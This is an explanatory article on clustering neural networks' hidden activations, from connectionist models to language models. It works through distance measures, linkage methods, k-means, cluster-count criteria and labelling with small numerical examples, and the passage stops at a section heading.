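# Clustering a neural network's hidden activations: how to do it and what it leaves out

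## What hidden activations are and what it means to cluster them

A neural network's hidden activations are the responses of its internal units to an input. To cluster them, an analyst feeds a trained network many inputs, records the activations for each one, and groups the inputs that produced similar activations. The groups describe which inputs the network represents as similar. In a network that predicts the next word of a sentence, for example, nouns may end up in one group and verbs in another, although nobody supplied those categories during training.

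### Units, weights and training

A neural network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, called its activation value. Input units take their values from outside the network (the brightness of a pixel, say), output units hold the network's answer, and the units in between are called hidden units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a positive or negative number.

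The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes the usual way to calculate a unit's value, which is to multiply the value of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, add the products, and pass the sum through an activation function. Suppose two input units have the values 1 and 0.5, and their connections to a hidden unit have the weights 0.8 and −0.4. The products are 0.8 and −0.2, which add up to 0.6. A common S-shaped activation function, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns 0.6 into about 0.65, which is the hidden unit's value.

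The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes backpropagation, the most common procedure for setting a network's weights. The weights start out random. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times. The desired outputs directly constrain only the output units. The procedure doesn't specify what any hidden unit should respond to, so the analyst has to find that out afterwards.

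### Activation vectors and activation space

Feed one input into a trained network and write down the values of all the units in one hidden layer, always in the same order. That list is the activation vector for the input. Here are three invented ones, from a layer with three hidden units:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
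| runs | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Each word has three numbers, so it is a point in a cube. With two hidden units it would be a point in a square, and with 80 it is a point in an 80-dimensional space, which can't be drawn but where the same arithmetic applies. This space, with one dimension per hidden unit, is the layer's activation space.

Nearness in activation space is the usual measure of how alike two responses are. The most familiar distance is the Euclidean one, the length of the straight line between two points:

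$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{(x_1-y_1)^2 + (x_2-y_2)^2 + \dots + (x_n-y_n)^2}$$

For "cat" and "dog" this comes to 0.14, for "dog" and "runs" to 1.14, and for "cat" and "runs" to 1.24. So in this layer, the two nouns' activations are much closer to each other than to the verb's.

The distance uses all the columns of the table because hidden units seldom specialise in one recognisable thing each. In one early network, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, training produced two characteristic patterns across the whole hidden layer, one for consonants and one for vowels, rather than a separate unit for each. Someone reading the columns one at a time would miss these patterns.

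### Why analysts turn to activations before weights

The weights determine everything the network does, but they are hard to read directly, partly because there are so many of them. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, a study of an early network that converted English spelling into speech sounds, ruled out direct inspection for networks with hundreds of hidden units and tens of thousands of weights or more.

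A second obstacle is that two copies of the same network, trained on the same task from different random starts, usually perform about equally well but have weights with no obvious similarity. Part of the difference is just the order of the hidden units. If we swap the first and third hidden units in the example above, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly what it did before, but its list of weights looks different. A layer of three units allows 6 such orderings, and a layer of 80 allows about $7 \times 10^{118}$. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (2026) attributes the existence of exponentially many equivalent weight settings to this symmetry.

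Reordering the coordinates doesn't change the distances between points. "Cat" becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) and "dog" becomes (0.1, 0.3, 0.8), but the squared differences add up to the same total. Rotating the whole space doesn't change Euclidean distances either. This matters because *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports comparisons of separately trained networks in which the same input has different coordinates in each run, but the overall arrangement of inputs lines up.

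Distances even let us compare layers of different sizes, because 100 inputs yield 4,950 pairwise distances in any network. This answers an objection the philosophers Fodor and Lepore raised in 1992, that nobody had explained how to compare two networks with different numbers of units, since their activation vectors differ in length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Laakso and Cottrell (2000), who defined a similarity measure for networks of different structure and found strongly similar activation patterns in networks trained on the same task.

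Early evidence suggests that the groupings carry over too. Churchland and Sejnowski (1990) reported in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* that when copies of the spelling-to-sound network were trained from different random starts, their individual units behaved very differently, but all the copies had similar clusterings.

Trained networks can have similar activations despite different weights, but their weights also have something in common. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes the conjecture that, after a suitable reordering of units, one can usually move in a straight line from one trained network's weights to another's without much loss of performance along the way. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) found that the weights of about 500 image models largely share a small set of directions, as do the weights of 50 language models. Neither of these regularities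 shows which inputs a given network represents as similar.

Activations are only partly consistent across separately trained networks. *Convergent Learning* (2015) found that networks from different random starts shared a core of features, but that some rarer features were learned by one network and not another. Comparisons over the following decade have mostly strengthened the case for agreement. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), representations can be similar across random starts, widths and architectures, and increasingly so as models get larger and better. However, *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) followed 20 pairs of networks with different training histories through 10,000 updates of common training. Average accuracy ended at 98.6% and 98.5%, but the paired networks still disagreed on 2.7% of individual predictions,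 and a measure of how much their earlier training still affected their hidden layers stayed clearly above zero. An analyst who has clustered one network's activations should therefore not assume that a retrained copy would give the same groups, and should trust fine distinctions less than broad ones.

### Clusters, partitions and equivalence classes

A cluster is, roughly, a set of points that lie closer to one another than to the points outside it. Statisticians have no agreed definition, according to Hennig (2015) in *What are the true clusters?*, and he thinks this is with good reason, because people cluster data for different purposes and need different kinds of group for each. He distinguishes realist aims from constructive ones. A researcher with a realist aim hopes to discover a division that exists in the data's subject matter, for example when asking whether a network separates nouns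 from verbs. A researcher with a constructive aim only needs the data split up in a convenient way, for example to turn a million activation vectors into a browsable list, and groups can be good enough for that even if they would be worthless as evidence about nouns and verbs.

The common methods produce a partition, which puts each input in exactly one group. (Other methods let groups overlap or leave some inputs out.) Each group in a partition is an equivalence class, meaning that its members are treated as interchangeable. Once "cat" and "dog" are both in cluster 1, the partition doesn't record the 0.14 between them. In the older literature, Churchland and Sejnowski use "equivalence class" differently, for the set of networks that result from different random starts.

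Behind every partition stands an equivalence relation, and the textbook chapter *Equivalence Relations* treats the two as different presentations of the same structure. An equivalence relation has three properties:

- Everything stands in the relation to itself.
- If A stands in it to B, then B stands in it to A.
- If A stands in it to B, and B to C, then A stands in it to C.

"Born in the same year as" has all three. "Similar to" has the first two and can lack the third, which is called transitivity.

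The three words above show this. If we count two inputs as similar when their distance is at most 1.2, then "cat" is similar to "dog" (0.14) and "dog" is similar to "runs" (1.14), but "cat" is not similar to "runs" (1.24). None of the five ways to partition three items reproduces these facts. Grouping all three words puts "cat" and "runs" in the same cluster, and every other partition separates at least one pair of similar words.

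In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré describes experiments on touch in which people could not tell a weight of 10 grammes from one of 11, or 11 from 12, but could easily tell 10 from 12. He wrote the result as A = B, B = C, A < C, and found it logically intolerable. He resolved the contradiction by supposing that A does differ from B, and B from C, but that our senses are too coarse to detect these differences. Distances between activations are exact numbers, so the contradiction arises only when the analyst replaces them with a yes-or-no judgment about whether two activations are alike.

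A longer chain might have eleven inputs, spaced evenly along a line at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. A method that links each input to its neighbours puts all eleven into one cluster, including the two ends. A method that cuts the line in the middle separates 0.5 from 0.6, which are neighbours, and groups 0 with 0.5, which are five times as far apart. Nothing in the spacing favours a cut there over a cut anywhere else, so the boundary comes from the method.

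Some data do separate into groups. If the threshold for the three words is 0.5 instead of 1.2, "cat" and "dog" are similar, "runs" is similar to neither, and the relation is transitive. Any threshold from 0.15 to 1.13 gives the same result, because there is a wide gap in the distances. A partition that follows such a gap has much better support than one that cuts through an even spread, but someone still has to decide that this gap is the one that matters. A clustering algorithm returns groups in both cases, and the list of groups looks just as clear-cut for evenly spaced points as for separated ones.

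### Similarity, processing and learning

It helps to separate three questions about a trained network:

- *Static structure.* Which inputs does the network represent as alike?
- *Dynamics.* How does one internal state lead to the next?
- *Learning.* How did the weights come to be what they are?

Clustering summarises the static similarity structure of a network's activations, meaning which inputs lie near which others in activation space, with the weights fixed and the order of processing ignored. It starts from a table of activation vectors, with one row per input. Shuffling the rows does not change the distance between any two inputs, so these distances carry no information about the order of the inputs. The table also leaves out the network's weights, both the current ones and those from earlier in training.

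The dynamic question is clearest in recurrent networks, which feed the hidden activation vector back in with the next input, so each state depends on the previous one. Jeffrey Elman's 1990 word-prediction network is an example. Clustering can show that its vectors for "boy" and "cat" are close together, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it doesn't show how context determines the way the network represents a particular word. Elman used principal component analysis for sentences with several nested clauses in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*. This method finds the directions along which activation vectors vary most.

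Clustering a trained network's activations doesn't show how the network learned. Churchland and Sejnowski remark that a network "does not leave an explanation of its travels through weight space", and many different courses of learning could produce the same clusters. An analyst can cluster the same network at several points during training and compare the results, but finding the rule that governs the changes between them requires another kind of study.

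### From connectionism to language models

The method entered neural network research in the late 1980s with connectionism, the movement in cognitive science that modelled mental abilities with networks of simple units. NETtalk, the spelling-to-sound network, and Elman's word network became the standard examples, and many studies of recurrent networks in the early 1990s followed them. Later work on language models applied the method at a larger scale. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) describes a 2022 study that found 1,000 clusters in the activations of BERT, a model with 110 million weights. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the method to a model that controls robots, and *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) treats it as the established technique and offers a more scalable way to group a language model's hidden states. *unsupervised feature discovery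 via simple clustering* cites Elman and repeats the exercise on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about seven billion weights. Its author knew of no earlier research that used clustering to discover features in large language models, though the BERT study comes close.

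## Carrying out a cluster analysis, and what each step discards

To cluster a network's activations, the analyst chooses a layer and a set of inputs, records the activation vectors, averages them or keeps each one, and rescales them. The analyst then picks a distance measure, runs a clustering algorithm, decides how many groups to keep, and labels the groups. Each step makes the result easier to read but discards some information about the network, most of which can't be recovered from the finished groups.

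The analyst should first decide what question the clustering is meant to answer. Moisl's *Cluster Analysis for Corpus Linguistics* (2015) treats cluster analysis as a way to generate hypotheses, which the researcher then tests on fresh data. For a network, that means holding some inputs back. If a clustering of 500 words suggests that the network separates nouns from verbs, the analyst can test the idea on another 500.

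The steps are easiest to follow on an example small enough to check by hand. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, and four inputs produce these invented activations:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| c | 0.31 | 0.2 |
| d | 0.43 | 0.8 |

### Choosing the layer and the inputs

A modern network can have dozens of hidden layers, so an analyst has to choose which to cluster. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, the study of a robot-controlling model, clustered the last layer of the part that processes images and instructions, and a series of layers in the part that produces movements. The groups became more consistent from layer to layer towards the output, which an analyst who clustered only one early layer would have missed. Clustering several layers takes more computing time and produces more groups to interpret,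 but it's safer when the analyst doesn't know where in the network a distinction arises.

The choice of inputs can create or remove a gap. The four inputs are almost evenly spaced on unit 1. If the analyst leaves out c, the remaining values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.43, which look like a pair and an outlier. The network hasn't changed, and the gap between b and d exists only because c is missing from the sample.

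Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem, because twenty almost identical inputs, such as successive frames of a video, form a tight cluster in nearly any network. The robot study took every tenth sample to spread its 24,000 samples evenly over the recordings.

### Recording the vectors, and averaging them or not

Here are the Euclidean distances between the four inputs, first for an analyst who recorded only unit 1 and then for one who recorded both units:

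| Pair | Unit 1 only | Both units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a and b | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| b and c | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| c and d | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| a and c | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| b and d | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| a and d | 0.33 | 0.68 |

The nearest neighbour of a is b when measured on unit 1 alone, but c on both units. A description based on only some of the units can therefore be wrong about the whole layer, even if every number in it is correct.

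The same item often occurs many times, such as a word in many sentences, so the analyst has to choose between one average vector per word and one vector per occurrence. Averaging suits questions about words in general and evens out random variation between sentences, but it also removes any effect of context.

We can measure the loss by splitting the total variation into two parts. Murtagh and Legendre (2011), in *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method*, give the identity in terms of variances. Written with sums of squares, it is

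$$\sum_{x} \lVert x-m \rVert^2 \;=\; \sum_{q} n_q \lVert m_q-m \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{q}\sum_{x \in q} \lVert x-m_q \rVert^2$$

where $m$ is the average of all the points, and $m_q$ is the average of the $n_q$ points in group $q$. The left side is the total. On the right, the first term is the variation between groups, which survives when the group's average replaces its members, and the second is the variation within groups, which doesn't. The share of variance that a grouping keeps is the between-group term divided by the total.

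Suppose a and d are two occurrences of one word, and b and c are two occurrences of another. On unit 1 the words' averages are 0.265 and 0.255. The total sum of squares is 0.0606 and the between-group part is 0.0001, so averaging keeps about 0.2% of the variance. The averages make the two words look almost identical, although the two occurrences of the first word are 0.33 apart. This is an extreme case, but an analyst can calculate the same figure before deciding whether to average.

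*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) describes one compromise, in which the analyst drops words that occur fewer than five times and keeps up to 20 randomly chosen occurrences of each remaining word as separate points. This preserves some effects of context without letting common words dominate the data.

Researchers can also average over the parts of a single input. The robot study averaged over all the tokens (the small pieces of text and image the model processes), so its vectors no longer showed what each part of the image or instruction had contributed. When the researchers instead used vectors from the image-and-instruction part of the model, and weighted each token by the attention it received from the movement layers, a standard score for the separation of clusters rose from 0.08 to 0.14. The two scores are for different vectors, so the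 increase doesn't mean that the new clusters described the original activations better.

### Rescaling the activations

A unit whose values vary widely affects Euclidean distances more than one whose values hardly change. In the example, unit 2 accounts for 86% of the total sum of squares, so adding it changes the neighbours.

That influence is justified in some networks but not in others. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass positive sums on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If we multiply such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, its activations become ten times as large, but the network's output stays the same for every input. If we do this to unit 1, a's nearest neighbour is b again, at a distance of 1.17, with c at 2.10. So two networks that give the same outputs can have different neighbours in activation space.

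Standardising removes this problem. For each unit, the analyst subtracts the unit's average over all inputs and divides by its standard deviation, so that every unit varies by the same amount. In the example, a's nearest neighbour after standardising is c, however large unit 1's values were originally. But a unit that barely responds to anything now has as much influence as one that responds strongly, and its small fluctuations may be noise. In the example, the distance from a to c rises from the original 0.21 to 1.71 and the distance from a to b rises from 0.61 to 2.16, so the relative difference between the two distances is much smaller.

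The analyst often needs to reduce the number of dimensions in a large layer too. Principal component analysis, the method Elman used, rotates the axes of activation space to line up with the directions of greatest variance. The analyst then keeps the first few axes and drops the rest. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reduced vectors of 2,880 values to 100 components this way and kept 77.84% of the variance.

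Reducing the number of dimensions can change the groups drastically. With its original vectors, the robot study found an average of about 15,704 clusters among 24,000 samples, most of them containing only one or a few samples. After a reduction to 100 dimensions, it found about 26. The researchers attribute the first figure to the large number of dimensions, since distances become less informative as dimensions multiply. They also had to choose new distance thresholds after the reduction, so the reduction alone may not explain the difference. Neither figure is the number of things that the robot model distinguishes. A direction with little variance can still matter to the network if the next layer gives it large weights.

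### Euclidean or cosine distance

Euclidean distance depends on both the direction and the length of the activation vectors. The main alternative is cosine distance, which depends only on direction:

$$d_{\cos}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, measured at the origin (the point where all activations are zero). Cosine distance suits an analyst who believes that the pattern across units carries the meaning and the overall strength of the response doesn't matter. If strength does matter, for instance because it reflects how confident the network is, cosine distance discards that information.

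On unit 1 alone, every cosine distance in the example is zero, because all four activations are positive and so point the same way. With both units, a and d become nearest neighbours, at a cosine distance of 0.0004, although they are the farthest apart by Euclidean distance. Their cosine distance is small because unit 2's activation is about twice unit 1's for both inputs.

Cosine distance also depends on where the origin is. If the analyst first subtracts each unit's average, a is closest to c and b is closest to d, as with Euclidean distance. Subtracting averages does not change Euclidean distances. A report of a cosine clustering should therefore state whether the researchers centred the data first.

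Some studies use cosine distance without naming it. If every vector has length 1, then

$$\lVert x-y \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert y \rVert^2 - 2\,x\cdot y = 2\,d_{\cos}(x,y)$$

so Euclidean distance puts the pairs in the same order as cosine distance. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* scaled its vectors to length 1 before clustering them, and its groups therefore ignore how strong the responses were.

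### Building a tree

Agglomerative clustering builds groups from the bottom up. Gagolewski, Cena and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Clustering with OWA-based Linkages, the Lance–Williams Formula, and Dendrogram Inversions*, set out the general scheme:

1. Put each of the $n$ points in a cluster of its own.
2. Find the two clusters that are closest to each other and merge them.
3. Repeat step 2 until one cluster contains everything, which takes $n-1$ merges.

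The distance between two single points is just the distance chosen earlier. For larger clusters the analyst needs a linkage, a rule that defines the distance between two groups of points. *Hierarchical Aggregation Clustering Algorithms Derived from the Bi-partial Objective Function* (2026) still counts procedures with the classical linkages among the most popular clustering algorithms. For clusters $U$ and $V$, with $|U|$ and $|V|$ points and centroids $m_U$ and $m_V$, the four main ones are:

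- *Single linkage* takes the closest pair: $\min_{u \in U,\, v \in V} \lVert u-v \rVert$.
- *Complete linkage* takes the farthest pair: $\max_{u \in U,\, v \in V} \lVert u-v \rVert$.
- *Average linkage* takes the mean over all pairs: $\frac{1}{|U||V|}\sum_{u \in U}\sum_{v \in V} \lVert u-v \rVert$.
- *Ward linkage* takes the amount by which a merge would increase the within-group sum of squares: $\frac{|U||V|}{|U|+|V|} \lVert m_U-m_V \rVert^2$.

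When the algorithm is run on unit 1 alone, a and b merge first with every linkage, at a distance of 0.10. With single linkage, the distance from {a,b} to c is the distance from b to c, 0.11. That is less than the 0.12 between c and d, so c joins {a,b}, and d joins last at 0.12. With complete linkage, the distance from {a,b} to c is the distance from a to c, 0.21, so c merges with d instead, and the two pairs merge at 0.33.

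| Linkage | Distances at the three merges | Last two groups | Variance kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single | 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | {a,b,c} and {d} | 64% |
| Complete | 0.10, 0.12, 0.33 | {a,b} and {c,d} | 80% |
| Average | 0.10, 0.12, 0.22 | {a,b} and {c,d} | 80% |
| Ward | 0.0050, 0.0072, 0.0484 | {a,b} and {c,d} | 80% |

Single and complete linkage group c differently because of a difference of 0.01 between two gaps. An analyst has a reason to prefer complete linkage when looking for compact groups and single linkage when looking for a chain of gradually changing inputs, so the higher figure in the last column doesn't make complete linkage correct.

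With both units, single and complete linkage produce the same two groups. Both merge a and c at 0.21, then b and d at 0.23. The two pairs merge at 0.61 with single linkage and 0.68 with complete linkage. Grouping the items as {a,c} and {b,d} keeps 88% of the variance. Agreement between linkages is reassuring when there is a wide gap between merge distances, as there is here.

Single linkage can follow long or curved groups, but a few intermediate points can make it join two separate groups. Complete linkage limits how far apart the members of a cluster can be, but it separates some close neighbours, such as b and c. Average linkage is a compromise, and practitioners often consider it one of the best options, according to *Data Aggregation for Hierarchical Clustering* (2023). Ward linkage keeps groups compact around their centroids and assumes Euclidean geometry, while the other three work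 with any distance.

Centroid linkage uses the distance between the two clusters' centroids. It can produce inversions, where a later merge happens at a smaller distance than an earlier one. For example, if three points are all 1 apart, two of them merge at a distance of 1, and the third is then only 0.87 from their centroid. Trees with inversions are awkward to draw and to cut.

#### How software updates the distances

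After each merge, a program needs the new cluster's distance to every other cluster. It can get this without going back to the individual points. If clusters $u$ and $v$ merge, the Lance–Williams formula gives the distance from any other cluster $z$ to the result:

$$d(z, u \cup v) = \alpha_u\, d(z,u) + \alpha_v\, d(z,v) + \beta\, d(u,v) + \gamma\, \lvert d(z,u)-d(z,v) \rvert$$

Gagolewski and colleagues list the coefficients for the common linkages. In the table, $n_u$, $n_v$ and $n_z$ are the numbers of points in the three clusters, $p = n_u+n_v$ is the size of the merged cluster, and $t = p+n_z$ is the size of all three together:

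| Linkage | $\alpha_u$ | $\alpha_v$ | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single | $\frac12$ | $\frac12$ | 0 | $-\frac12$ |
| Complete | $\frac12$ | $\frac12$ | 0 | $\frac12$ |
| Average | $n_u/p$ | $n_v/p$ | 0 | 0 |
| Ward | $(n_u+n_z)/t$ | $(n_v+n_z)/t$ | $-n_z/t$ | 0 |

Single linkage uses the smaller of the two distances, which equals half their sum minus half their difference. In the example, the distance from c to {a,b} is $\frac12(0.21+0.11)-\frac12(0.10) = 0.11$.

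Ward linkage needs *squared* distances in this formula. Murtagh and Legendre found that two functions in the statistics program R, both labelled as Ward's method, gave different results on the same input because one required the user to square the distances first. Giving that function ordinary distances can produce a quite different tree. Implementations also report different heights. The last merge in the example appears at either 0.0968 or its square root, 0.31, and the increase in the sum of squares is half the first figure, 0.0484. It is worth checking which convention each program uses before comparing their Ward trees.

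### What the tree keeps of the distances

A dendrogram shows the sequence of merges, and the height of each join gives the distance at which it happened. *Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development*, by Tenorio and Tom, uses cluster plots to group a network's letter-to-sound mappings. In these plots, the vertical lines show distances between clusters, and the length of the horizontal lines means nothing. The order of the leaves in a dendrogram is also partly arbitrary. The two branches at any join can be swapped, so a tree with four leaves has eight equally correct drawings. One drawing of the complete-linkage tree has the order b, a, d, c, which puts a next to d, the input farthest from it.

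The tree also replaces the original distance between two inputs with a *tree distance*, the height at which they first share a cluster. Single linkage makes distant inputs look close. In the single-linkage tree for unit 1, a and d have a tree distance of 0.12, although they are 0.33 apart. Complete linkage makes close inputs look distant, and in its tree b and c have a tree distance of 0.33, although they are 0.11 apart.

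This distortion is unavoidable for most data, because tree distances without inversions satisfy a strict condition, the ultrametric inequality:

$$d(i,j) \le \max\{d(i,k),\, d(k,j)\}$$

The original distances in the example violate it. The distance from a to d is 0.33, which is greater than both 0.10 (a to b) and 0.23 (b to d). So no tree can reproduce all six distances.

The inequality also lets us cut a tree into groups. Suppose we count two inputs as alike if their tree distance is at most some height $h$. If i is like k and k is like j, then both distances on the right of the inequality are at most $h$, so i is like j. Ordinary similarity isn't always transitive in this way. A dendrogram is therefore a series of partitions, one for each range of heights, which the algorithm produces by changing the original distances that violate the inequality.

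The compression grows with the number of inputs. A tree for 100 inputs has 99 merges, so at most 99 different heights replace the 4,950 pairwise distances.

### k-means

The k-means algorithm produces a single partition and no tree. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. The algorithm then looks for $k$ centroids that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\varphi = \sum_{x} \min_{c \in C} \lVert x-c \rVert^2$$

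$\varphi$ is the sum of each point's squared distance to the nearest centroid in $C$. Once every centroid is the average of its points, $\varphi$ equals the within-group sum of squares from the earlier identity. So k-means and Ward linkage have the same objective, but Ward linkage can't undo a merge.

Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2006), in *k-means++*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Choose $k$ starting centroids, usually data points picked at random.
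2. Assign every point to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments no longer change.

Neither step 2 nor step 3 can increase $\varphi$, and there are only finitely many ways to assign the points, so the procedure always stops, though not necessarily at the best partition.

For unit 1 with $k=2$, if the starting centroids are a and d, then b joins a, and c joins d. The centroids move to 0.15 and 0.37, no point changes cluster, and the algorithm stops with $\varphi = 0.0122$. If the starting centroids are c and d, then a and b join c, and the centroids move to 0.203 and 0.43. Input c, at 0.31, is 0.107 from the first centroid and 0.12 from the second, so it stays in the first cluster. The algorithm stops at {a,b,c} and {d} with $\varphi = 0.0221$, almost twice as high. Two of the six possible pairs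 of starting points lead to this worse result.

The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest $\varphi$. Arthur and Vassilvitskii proposed a way to choose better starts. Their method picks the first centroid at random and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen, which tends to spread the centroids out. They proved that the expected value of $\varphi$ is then at most $8(\ln k + 2)$ times the lowest possible value. This guarantee is loose, a factor of about 34 for ten clusters, but ordinary k-means has none. On 10,000 artificial points around ten well-separated centres, ordinary k-means averaged a $\varphi$ of 10,898 over 20 runs, and the new method averaged 5.1.

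Most of that benefit depends on the groups being separated. For the four almost evenly spaced inputs, the improved start lowers the chance of ending at the worse partition only from 33% to 32%.

The choice between a tree and k-means often depends mainly on memory. According to *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, hierarchical clustering gives coherent groups but needs memory that grows with the square of the number of points, while k-means is fast but its groups may be less coherent. A set of 25,000 vectors has about 312 million pairwise distances, which fit in an ordinary computer's memory. The full set of 153,622 vectors in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* has 11.8 billion. K-means doesn't give the nested clusters that a tree does. A separate run with $k=3$ need not split one of the clusters from the run with $k=2$, so the analyst can't read the results as broader and narrower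 categories.

Both approaches assign every input to a cluster. That study also tried HDBSCAN, which forms clusters only where points are dense and left 77.1% of the vectors unassigned as noise. The researchers chose k-means with 12 clusters for their main analysis, partly because it covers all the data. That's reasonable for dividing up a long record of a model's reasoning, but the HDBSCAN result suggests that much of the data doesn't fall into dense groups, which the 12 clusters alone don't show.

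### Choosing the number of clusters

Cutting a tree at a given height turns it into a partition. On unit 1, cutting the single-linkage tree at 0.115 gives two clusters, and cutting it at 0.105 gives three. The simplest approach is to cut where the tree has a long vertical stretch without merges, but this can mislead with complete linkage. In the example, the complete-linkage heights jump from 0.12 to 0.33, but four evenly spaced points also produce a last merge at three times the height of the others.

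Different layers also need different heights. In the robot study, the best heights for the original vectors were about 9 in the image-and-instruction layer and between 85 and 110 in the movement layers, because their activations differed so much in scale.

Another common guide is the within-group sum of squares, $W_k$, for each number of clusters $k$. Tibshirani and Walther (2005) describe the folk rule that the right $k$ is at the "elbow", where the curve stops falling steeply. For unit 1, the smallest possible values of $W_k$ for $k = 1$ to $4$ are 0.0606, 0.0122, 0.0050 and 0, with an apparent elbow at two clusters. But splitting four evenly spaced points into two pairs also keeps 80% of the variance, so the 80% for complete linkage above is no evidence of two groups.

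#### Silhouettes

Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, proposed a score for each individual point. For point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster. Find its average distance to each of the other clusters, and let $b(i)$ be the smallest of these. The silhouette value is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\, b(i)\}}$$

A point's silhouette runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means the point sits well inside its cluster, a value near 0 means it lies between two clusters, and a negative value means it is closer on average to another cluster. A point alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. To choose the number of clusters, $k$, the analyst calculates the average silhouette for several values of $k$ and picks the one with the highest average.

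For the single-linkage groups {a,b,c} and {d}, input c has $a = 0.16$ and $b = 0.12$, so its silhouette is −0.25. The average silhouette over all four inputs is 0.21 for this grouping, 0.47 for {a,b} and {c,d}, and 0.15 for the three clusters {a,b}, {c} and {d}, so the two pairs score highest. With both units, {a,c} and {b,d} have an average silhouette of 0.65.

The silhouette is useful for finding points whose cluster membership is doubtful. It is less useful for deciding whether there are any groups, because it needs at least two clusters and so can't be used to test whether one fits better. Four evenly spaced points split into two pairs still score 0.47. The average can also be high just because of an outlier. In Rousseeuw's example, seven identical points and one distant outlier score 0.88. Because the silhouette uses average distances, it favours compact, roughly round clusters over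 long ones.

#### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, compare the data with data that have no groups. The analyst generates many artificial datasets from a reference distribution, for example by spreading points evenly over the range of the real data, and clusters each of them in the same way. The gap statistic is

$$\text{Gap}(k) = E^*[\log W_k] - \log W_k$$

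where $E^*$ is the average over the artificial datasets. A large gap means that $k$ clusters fit the real data better than they fit structureless data. The standard rule takes the smallest $k$ for which $\text{Gap}(k) \ge \text{Gap}(k+1) - s_{k+1}$, where $s_{k+1}$ allows for the random error of the simulation. Unlike the silhouette, this rule can return one cluster.

The answer depends on which reference distribution represents "no groups", because different distributions give different gaps. It also depends on whether the gap is computed with the logarithm of $W_k$. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) suggests using $W_k$ itself, and reports that every $k$ that passes the original inequality also passes the new one, but not the reverse. An analyst who takes the smallest passing $k$ will therefore get the same number of clusters or fewer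 without the logarithm.

#### Dynamic tree cutting

Sometimes no single cut height suits every branch of a tree. Suppose one branch contains two tight clusters that merge at 0.15, and another branch is one loose cluster whose members merge at heights of up to 0.20. A cut below 0.15 splits the loose cluster, a cut above 0.20 joins the two tight ones, and a cut between those heights does both.

*Dynamic Tree Cut* (Langfelder, Zhang and Horvath, 2009) selects branches by their shape instead of cutting the tree at a constant height, so it can find clusters nested inside others. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size and how readily the program splits a branch, and inputs on small or straggling branches can remain unassigned. This method suits trees in which some categories are much tighter than others. However, the clusters now depend on these settings instead of a cut height, so the analyst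 should check that small changes to them leave the main groups intact.

None of these methods establishes whether the groups are real; that requires separate tests. Cutting the tree leaves only a list of which inputs are grouped together. It discards the merge heights, which show whether two clusters were close to each other or whether a slightly lower cut would have split one of them.

### Labelling the groups

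An algorithm returns numbered clusters, such as cluster 1 and cluster 2. An analyst can name them by looking at typical members or by comparing the clusters with categories from elsewhere.

The robot study took the first approach. It selected the five samples nearest to each centroid, had a vision-language model summarise each one, and had the same model combine the summaries into a label. Examples near the centroid are easy to find and usually clear, but they show little about the edge of the cluster. In {a,b,c}, the centroid is 0.203 and b is almost exactly on it. A label based on b alone would not show that c is closer to d than to a. The robot study's labels were also similar to one another. Most described picking up objects and putting them into a container, so they did little to distinguish the clusters.

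*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) combined both approaches by comparing clusters of program code with grammatical tags from a standard parser, and by using human annotators and language models to look for categories that the tags lack. An advantage of external categories is that the analyst can measure how well the clusters match them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, the agreement between the 12 clusters and independent descriptions of what each sentence was doing was only 0.131, on a scale from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The researchers identified the clusters by number and did not treat them as meaningful categories in their calculations. This was the right decision, because a name such as "planning" would have suggested far more agreement than they had found.

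A label replaces everything that varies inside a cluster with one phrase. It also adds the analyst's own concept, which was never in the activations. The label does not establish whether the network treats the members of the cluster alike.

### Why the groups can't show which unit does what

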